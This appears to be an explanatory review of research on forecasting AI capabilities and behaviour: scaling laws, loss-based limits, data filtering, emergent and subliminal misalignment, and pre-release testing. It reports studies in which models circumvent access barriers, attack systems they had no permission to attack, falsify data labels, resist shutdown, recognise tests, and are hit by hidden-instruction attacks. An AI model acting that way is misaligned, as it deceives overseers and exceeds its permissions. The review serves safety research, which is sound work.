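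Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution to this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Finetuning models on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. The team measured how this shift depended on the number of examples, then extrapolated back to the point at which a model would succeed with hardly any. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. That is not far ahead, and the method requires examples of the task.

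Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used about 100 public models for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying factors accounted for most of the differences in the models' scores on standard tests, and that these factors rose regularly with computing power within each family of models. Abilities that had looked emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against the factors. The researchers could also use weaker models and simpler tests to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions to complete a task.

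A model's average score across many tasks is much easier to forecast than its score on a single task. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, Owen (2024) extrapolated results to models trained with ten times the computing power. The average error was 6 percentage points for overall performance on a hard subset of BIG-Bench and 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks, though the forecasts for individual tasks were still better than guessing.

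Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) give the most pessimistic assessment. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, they reanalysed published results and found that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. In the rest, performance improved abruptly, got worse, or showed no clear pattern. Small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely, and the choice of text for measuring loss could affect which training dataset seemed better.

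Forecasts have succeeded mainly on averages, on tests researchers already understood well, and on models not far beyond those they already had. Concerns about release usually involve a single ability, such as finding flaws in software, in a model well ahead of its predecessors. A forecast with an error of 18 points could easily be wrong about whether a new model will reach a threshold at which its developer has promised stronger safeguards.

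### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Performance on some tasks falls as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks where this happens and describe the 11 winners in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One task asked models to finish a famous saying with an unusual last word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending. Another told them to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit, and larger models were more likely to answer 3. The researchers thought some of these failures came from models repeating sequences they had memorised in training or imitating undesirable patterns in the text. If so, a larger model can be worse at following a simple instruction because it has learned its broad training data better.

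Downward trends in performance are no more dependable than upward ones. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested larger models, including PaLM, on 11 tasks where performance had fallen as models grew. Performance still fell with size on only four of them, and on six others it fell and then recovered. GPT-4 also reversed the decline on a task that involves judging whether a bet was sensible, regardless of its outcome. A developer who had measured that decline on smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do badly.

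### Pachocki's essay and the proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki's essay about the company's loss measurements. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, since a system that predicts text well can also store it in less space, and he argues that better compression is the main source of surprising new abilities. GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could use step-by-step reasoning well, which led OpenAI to train for it deliberately. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear in advance that this ability, or the later ones in cybersecurity and mathematics, would appear at the losses where they did.

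Pachocki's most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki says groundbreaking results began after the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He says solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about then appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly. According to the Free Press Journal, he warns of an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

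Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he writes, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A fall from 0.76 to that range would raise the typical probability of the correct token from about 47 per cent to about 50. Pachocki has access to all of OpenAI's results, so his uncertainty strongly supports the claim that developers can forecast loss without being able to forecast the abilities that come with it. It is weaker evidence that lower loss causes those abilities. As Mowshowitz points out, many things about the models were improving at the same time, so a jump in mathematics that coincided with a lower loss might have had another cause.

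Pachocki proposes that developers respond to this uncertainty by setting common limits. They would agree on a level of loss, combined with other measurements, and commit not to go beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set another limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects the main current auditing methods to become less effective as models improve, and models to become better at recognising tests. He also wants shared standards for testing these models by the time anyone first uses them.

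The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, supported the effort and said his company's MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, was in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's chart also shows a limit to forecasting loss itself. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. Extending the earlier line for nine months would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.017, but at the later rate the loss fell by about 0.117. Scaling laws relate loss to computing power and data, not to dates, so this difference does not show that they failed. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis, which would help to show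 whether they held.

Pachocki attributes the sudden fall mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, in an essay footnote reported by the Free Press Journal. The LessWrong user gw argues instead, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. gw offers this as the simplest explanation to rule out and does not claim to have proved it. Under either explanation, an outsider who did not know OpenAI's plans could not have forecast the fall from the chart.

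### Objections to loss as a common measure

The most technical objection concerns tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a passage into 250 tokens and its average loss is 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. A second model's tokenizer cuts the same passage into 320 tokens and its average loss is 0.70, for a total of 224. The second model would reach a fixed limit on loss per token sooner, even though it predicts the passage less well.

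This is fairly easy to fix. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes dividing each model's total loss by the same number of tokens, which in this example would give the rival 0.90 instead of 0.70. Suleyman suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes. Several OpenAI employees told Manheim that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. Manheim replied that people who want a fair rule should not leave others to explain why it needs adjusting.

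The choice of test text is harder to fix. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to the Hindustan Times, and the company admits that the sample is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurements. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz says the chart may not correct for this, though he doubts that Ord is right. Code is also only one kind of text. Smith, Richardson, Dodge and colleagues (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code rather than assume that a low loss on one kind implies a low loss on others.

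The model with the lower loss may not be the more accurate one, even on the same text with the same tokenizer. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model must also be sufficiently more accurate to have a lower loss. Suppose one model's top choice is correct for 90 per cent of tokens. It gives the correct token a probability of 0.6 in those cases and 0.3 in the rest, so its loss is 0.58. A second model's top choice is correct for 92 per cent of tokens, and it gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 in those cases and 0.001 in the rest. Its loss is higher, at 0.65, because its confident mistakes add so much to the total.

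According to Mint, Pachocki says one weakness of his measure is that the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. If it were 0.6, reducing the loss from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.3, the same reduction would remove a fifth. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as the loss nears its minimum, which would make it hard to space a fixed series of limits sensibly.

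A developer under a limit might also manipulate the score. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says that a company could surely make its loss look worse while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Manheim agrees that this would be easy but thinks most other measures would be easier to manipulate. Stein-Perlman also objects that a limit on training would let companies keep accumulating better methods. He would rather cap computing power or make companies wait before using a new model.

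### What the flat stretch says about pretraining data

The most damaging objection is that loss leaves out post-training. Jared Kaplan, who helped to discover scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reports the figures that Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

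| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. A loss limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The pattern was similar but smaller among Anthropic's models, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost identical losses. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, external auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

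Kaplan's evidence also complicates Pachocki's expectation that models will become harder to oversee as pretraining improves. IT之家 reports that an automated measure of misalignment in Anthropic's recent system cards falls as the pretrained model gets larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models have also become more aware of being evaluated, so the lower scores may partly reflect better behaviour during tests. He accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

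OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came mostly from post-training, which makes it harder to attribute every unexpected ability to broad pretraining data. Developers choose the tasks for post-training, so they should be less surprised when a model gets better at them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not on an index built from WeirdML, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

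The flat stretch in loss does not rule out a role for pretraining data, though. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge and post-training as letting it use that knowledge. If he is right, o1 and o3 may have drawn on abilities that were latent in models like GPT-4o, and OpenAI could not have measured those abilities from the loss. This would make forecasting harder still, because a model that had finished pretraining could become far more capable with no change in its loss. Two models with equal loss may also have learned from different text, since OpenAI may have changed the mixture of data or the size of the model between them. To find out which behaviour comes from the data, researchers have to examine the data or change it and train again.

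## Can behaviour be predicted from what is in the training data?

Experiments that change a model's training data have found strong effects on its behaviour. Predicting these effects by reading the data beforehand is harder. Such predictions work best for factual knowledge on a topic chosen in advance, and much less well for dispositions.

### Removing knowledge from the training text

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on text without material related to biological weapons. They used another language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. Their strictest filter removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4 per cent of documents in the main stage of pretraining. In a milder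 version, a small classifier checked the documents flagged in the last stage, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models had as much training as the others.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. Filtered models did no better than chance on the second version and scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. They showed no apparent loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning.

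Filtering was also hard to undo, which matters most for models with open weights. Post-training safeguards tend to suppress knowledge without removing it, and one of the best, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when the researchers finetuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same finetuning did not affect the filtered models, which also resisted 10,000 steps of finetuning on 305 million tokens of the material the filter was meant to exclude.

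Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. A model that has never read about a subject can still understand a passage on it, so a search tool could supply much of what filtering removed. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts in this way, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both finetuned the model and supplied the passage.

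In another experiment, the team rewrote the hazardous documents to contain false biology and added them to the training text, expecting this to reduce the models' knowledge further. Instead, the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that any text resembling biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

In a similar experiment, Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). This cut the model's advantage over guessing by about a third on a test of harmful knowledge, without noticeable harm to its useful abilities.

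These results are good evidence that specialised knowledge comes from an identifiable part of the data and that a developer can predict what removing it will do. But someone first has to decide that the topic is dangerous. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* also removed so much text that, as the researchers acknowledge, there may be effects that standard tests would miss.

Filtering seems to work less well on dispositions. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pretraining and found that, after safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on that text. O'Brien's team suggests that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, which few documents contain, whereas it needs no particular knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request. Examples of bad behaviour in pretraining may even help a model learn during post-training what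 to avoid. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results of varying how much text about AI a model was trained on.

### What models learn from text about AI

Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about murderous computers, as well as technical papers on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes models behave worse. They pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

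The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could check whether the effects spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

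| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matching documents | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Before post-training, the results were roughly in the expected direction. Good examples helped far more than bad ones hurt, and only the effect of the good examples carried over to scenarios the documents had not covered.

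After all four models went through the same post-training, ranking them by their pretraining data would have put two in the wrong order. The model pretrained on extra documents about bad AI now made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think that more pretraining text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The model pretrained on good examples was still the best, making misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary-text model, when the researchers also instructed both to be helpful, honest and harmless.

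The experiment has clear limits. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world, and they were small by current standards. Pretraining each one took about 20,000 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to see how much the results varied by chance. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that large developers now rely on.

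### Narrow training with broad effects

Finetuning provides the strongest evidence that data can have effects nobody would guess. In emergent misalignment, a model finetuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to behave safely, on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the finetuned model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

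The team also finetuned a model on examples in which the user explicitly asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause the effect. A developer who counted security flaws in the two datasets would have expected the same result from both.

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by finetuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues finetuned models on chemistry questions from a website where users vote on answers, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted reply to each question. The downvoted replies caused more broad misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some. Some of the effect may therefore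 come from finetuning weakening earlier safety training, whatever the new examples contain.

The damage also varies by question. Zhang's team finetuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on insecure code and scored its answers from 0 for totally harmful to 100 for harmless. The average score fell from 97 to 80 on a question about making money quickly, but only from 99.9 to 99.0 on one about a dinner party, so a tester who asked only the second question would have found almost nothing wrong.

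In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least see that the examples are bad. Subliminal learning removes even that clue, because a model picks up a trait from data that never mentions it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who named the effect in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated it as follows:

1. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers in the required format.
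3. They finetuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student to name its favourite animal. It chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before finetuning.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, so the numbers did not contain a hidden message that every reader could decode. Cloud's team proved a result that helps to explain this. If a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, a sufficiently small training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. The same lists of numbers can therefore change one model and be harmless to another, and nobody can tell which models they will change just by reading them. But a developer who records which model wrote the data can be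 suspicious of it, because text from a misaligned teacher is a risk to any student from the same base model.

Removing visibly bad examples may not help much in related cases. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports an experiment with on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and training pulls them towards what a teacher model, here a misaligned one, would have written. A separate model discarded misaligned or incoherent answers before the student could learn from them, which removed 15 to 20 per cent. The student's misalignment rate hardly changed. For a Llama model, it was 39.6 per cent with the filter and 39.3 per cent without it, and two other model families gave similar results.

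### Can anyone see these effects coming?

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search that found 6,575 small finetuning datasets that looked ordinary but caused one of eight unwanted behaviours, including resistance to being shut down and recommending self-harm. They then asked machine learning researchers to predict a behaviour that each of 64 datasets, chosen to vary in difficulty, would cause. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86 per cent.

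The search was designed to find data that would fool readers, so these figures probably understate how well people would do with ordinary datasets. They do show that thousands of innocent-looking datasets with bad effects exist, and that a professional who reads one is unlikely to notice the problem. The frontier model's success is more encouraging, because software can read far more data than people can. But Ye and colleagues found that larger models were not reliably better at the task.

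Language models do worse at forecasting whether a problem will occur at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 5,000 questions about whether finetuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a failing such as deception or sycophancy. It measures forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the failing increased than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The 17 frontier models tested scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

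Breaking the problem up gave better results. A language model inspected the dataset and rated how coherently it pushed towards the failing in question, and how strongly it pushed towards bad behaviour of any kind. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the failing was after other finetuning runs and how often the model showed it before finetuning. This forecaster scored 0.80. In a test with equal numbers of cases where the failing did and did not increase, it was right about 70 per cent of the time.

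This comes closer to foresight than most work in the area, since the forecasts came before finetuning and the test used models and datasets the forecaster was not trained on. The models in the test were also stronger than those it was trained on, as they would be for a developer preparing a new release. But the forecaster was wrong in three cases out of ten. Chen and colleagues also used datasets of only 1,000 examples, supplied the list of 16 failings, and measured those failings with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecaster to clean a set of real chat data, models finetuned on the cleaned data usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

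Another approach is to examine the model's internal response to the data before finetuning. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a keyword search of a dataset gave no sign that finetuning on it would make a Qwen model prefer pandas. A method based on the model's internal response predicted that the preference would appear 23 per cent of the time. After finetuning, it appeared 63 per cent of the time, so the method gave a useful warning but badly underestimated the effect. In two comparisons, the method took between a tenth and a fifth as much processor time as finetuning.

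### How predictable is emergent misalignment?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, make the strongest claim for predictability. They argue that finetuning on bad examples affects a model's response to a prompt more the closer that prompt is to those examples in the model's internal representation. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Li's team recorded activations from the model before finetuning, both for the prompts in a finetuning dataset and for other prompts. They averaged the dataset's activations and measured how far each other prompt was from that average by the angle between the two lists, so that the distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

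The team then finetuned the model and had another language model score how evil its answers were, from 0 to 100. They sorted 822 prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. They then calculated the rank correlation between distance and average score, which would be −1 if the average score fell with every step away from the training data and 0 if there were no overall tendency. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The same models showed almost no such pattern before finetuning.

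The figure describes groups of prompts, and averaging hides a lot of variation between individual prompts. The researchers also reported results from the best layer for each model, although they found the pattern in many other layers. They chose the 822 prompts because a model told to be evil could give harmful answers to them, but this selection does not seem to have produced the result. Across all 2,000 candidate prompts, four models finetuned on insecure code averaged about −0.75.

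Small changes to a prompt are a more serious problem. When Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of a question, without really changing its meaning, the evil scores for different versions of the same question varied by 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not reliably predict which versions would get bad answers, or the effect of paraphrasing the question. The researchers found a direction in the activations that predicted some of this variation, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75, but they needed scores from the finetuned model to find it.

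Zhang's team also used another method to predict scores from activations before finetuning. They measured how strongly the activations for each test question pointed in 150 random directions, then fitted a formula to predict a harmlessness score from those 150 numbers. On held-out questions, the formula explained between 22 and 52 per cent of the variation in scores. In the best case, its typical error was about 16 points out of 100, compared with 24 for always guessing the average.

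Neither method can yet forecast a new model's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to scores from the finetuned model, so a developer would first have to train the misaligned model and test it on hundreds of questions. Li's distance requires no such scores, but it only ranks prompts by relative risk. It can't show whether a dataset will cause misalignment, because a prompt's distance from the centre can be measured for harmless datasets too. Li's team knew from earlier work that its datasets cause misalignment, and a developer who knew that would not use them.

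Both papers are better evidence that emergent misalignment follows regular patterns rather than occurring at random. A better theory might one day use those patterns to predict it from the data alone. Emergent misalignment also depends on details that few people would think to check. When Li's team rewrote the same bad advice as computer code, it caused much less misalignment. Across their comparisons, the code versions of a dataset had on average about half the effect of the advice versions.

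All of these forecasts concern finetuning on at most a few thousand examples. Nobody has shown that they work for pretraining, where the dataset is many millions of times larger and most of the text has no obvious slant.

### Tracing an output back to the data

After a model does something surprising, researchers can try to find which training documents were responsible. The most direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see whether the output changes, but a pretraining set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents. Each training run for Tice's fairly small models took 20,000 processor hours. At that rate, testing 100 million documents one at a time would take two trillion processor hours.

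Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. They ask how the model would have changed if one document had counted slightly more in training, and how that would have changed the probability of the output:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

∇L is the rate at which the loss on the document changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇f is the same rate for the logarithm of the output's probability. H describes how the training loss curves around the finished model, and so how far the weights would move before the loss on the rest of the data offset the change. Suppose a model had a single weight, with ∇L = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3. The influence would be −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. Giving the document 0.01 more importance in training would raise the logarithm of the output's probability by 0.015, making the output about 1.5 per cent more likely.

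H has an entry for every pair of weights in the model. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation of H to apply the method to models up to that size. They still had to calculate ∇L separately for each document they considered, which takes about as much computing as training on it, so searching all the pretraining text would take roughly as much computing as pretraining. They reduced the computing needed per output by shortlisting documents that shared distinctive words with the output, or by investigating many outputs at once.

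"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" (2023) estimated how much individual training passages influenced a model's outputs. Influence was usually spread over many documents, so a typical output did not come from memorising a handful of passages, and a developer could rarely have prevented it by removing one document. In small models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the output. In larger models, they more often shared an idea with it, sometimes across languages, which makes tracing more informative about what large models have learned. The estimates also had a strange weakness, because a passage's influence fell almost to zero if it mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order.

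Datamodels predict what a model trained on a given subset of the data will do with fixed test examples, according to *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026). Researchers train many models on different subsets, record the results and fit a formula to them. Unlike influence functions, the formula can in principle predict the effect of a subset nobody has tried. But if each run took as much computing as one of Tice's models, a thousand runs would take 20 million processor hours, and the formula would cover only the test examples the researchers had chosen.

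Tracing can help a developer find the cause of a fault and fix it in the next model. But it has to start from an output, so somebody must first get the model to misbehave, in testing or after release.

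## How much do tests before release reveal?

Once a model is finished, its developer can test its behaviour directly instead of predicting it from smaller models or training data. How much this reveals depends on the number of tests and how closely they resemble real use.

### What developers test, and who does the testing

Testers usually remove a model's restrictions before measuring its capabilities. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra succeeded 42.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship. Astra might have read about old flaws during training, so OpenAI also tested it on two new benchmarks.

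Developers test a model's dispositions by putting it in situations where misbehaving would help it finish a task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the model meets a barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent. In another test, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an easier target in a system the model had no permission to attack. Sol attacked it in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

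Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections resist attack. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5 per cent against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0 per cent against Sol.

OpenAI did most of this testing itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a near-final version. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public.

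A failure in testing shows that a model can fail in that way, at least under the test's conditions. A test that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Many published failure rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because testers deliberately choose difficult prompts.

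Readers also need to know how many trials a test included. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination test, not even the number of items. Without that number, nobody outside the company can judge how reliable a low error rate is.

### The arithmetic of rare behaviour

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that testers see no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A failure rate that high would produce about 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

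Suppose a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations. Testers would need to run about ten million conversations to expect to see one case, but a billion conversations after release would contain about 100.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
| 30 million | 95% |

One of Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra shows why the number of trials matters. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84 per cent chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound on the rate at 1.5 in 10,000.

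These bounds apply only to the situation tested. Apollo's 20,000 runs all used one task and one kind of instruction, so they cannot rule out falsified data in a different task. To bound failures in public use, testers would need a random sample of what the public will ask.

### Extrapolating from a small test

Counting failures loses information because it treats a query that nearly produced a dangerous answer the same as one that never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use that information to forecast failures that have not yet happened. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour in question. They can do this by sampling many answers to the same query or, with less computation, by calculating the probability the model gives to one particular harmful answer.

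The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The team found that Q(n) tends to grow with n in a regular way:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries in a small test. Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 0.01 per cent and the one-in-1,000 query has 0.1 per cent. The values of −ln Q are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases give 0.56 per cent for the one-in-10,000 query and 2.1 per cent for the one-in-100,000 query. A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries could therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 to elicit the behaviour about one time in fifty.

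Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. Forecasts that were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, occurred 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

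Most of these forecasts were for the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 per cent of cases, the team correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. It also assumes that the trend continues. The researchers never forecast for more than a thousand times as many queries as they tested. They expect the method to work for billions of queries, but checking this would have been too expensive. Most importantly for the argument about release, the method can forecast only behaviours that somebody has already named.

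### Replaying real conversations

Developers with millions of users have a better source of realistic tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI replays old conversations with a new model:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
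2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counts the known kinds.
4. After release, they make the same counts on real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table compares some of its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the actual rates, in cases per 100,000 responses.

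| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

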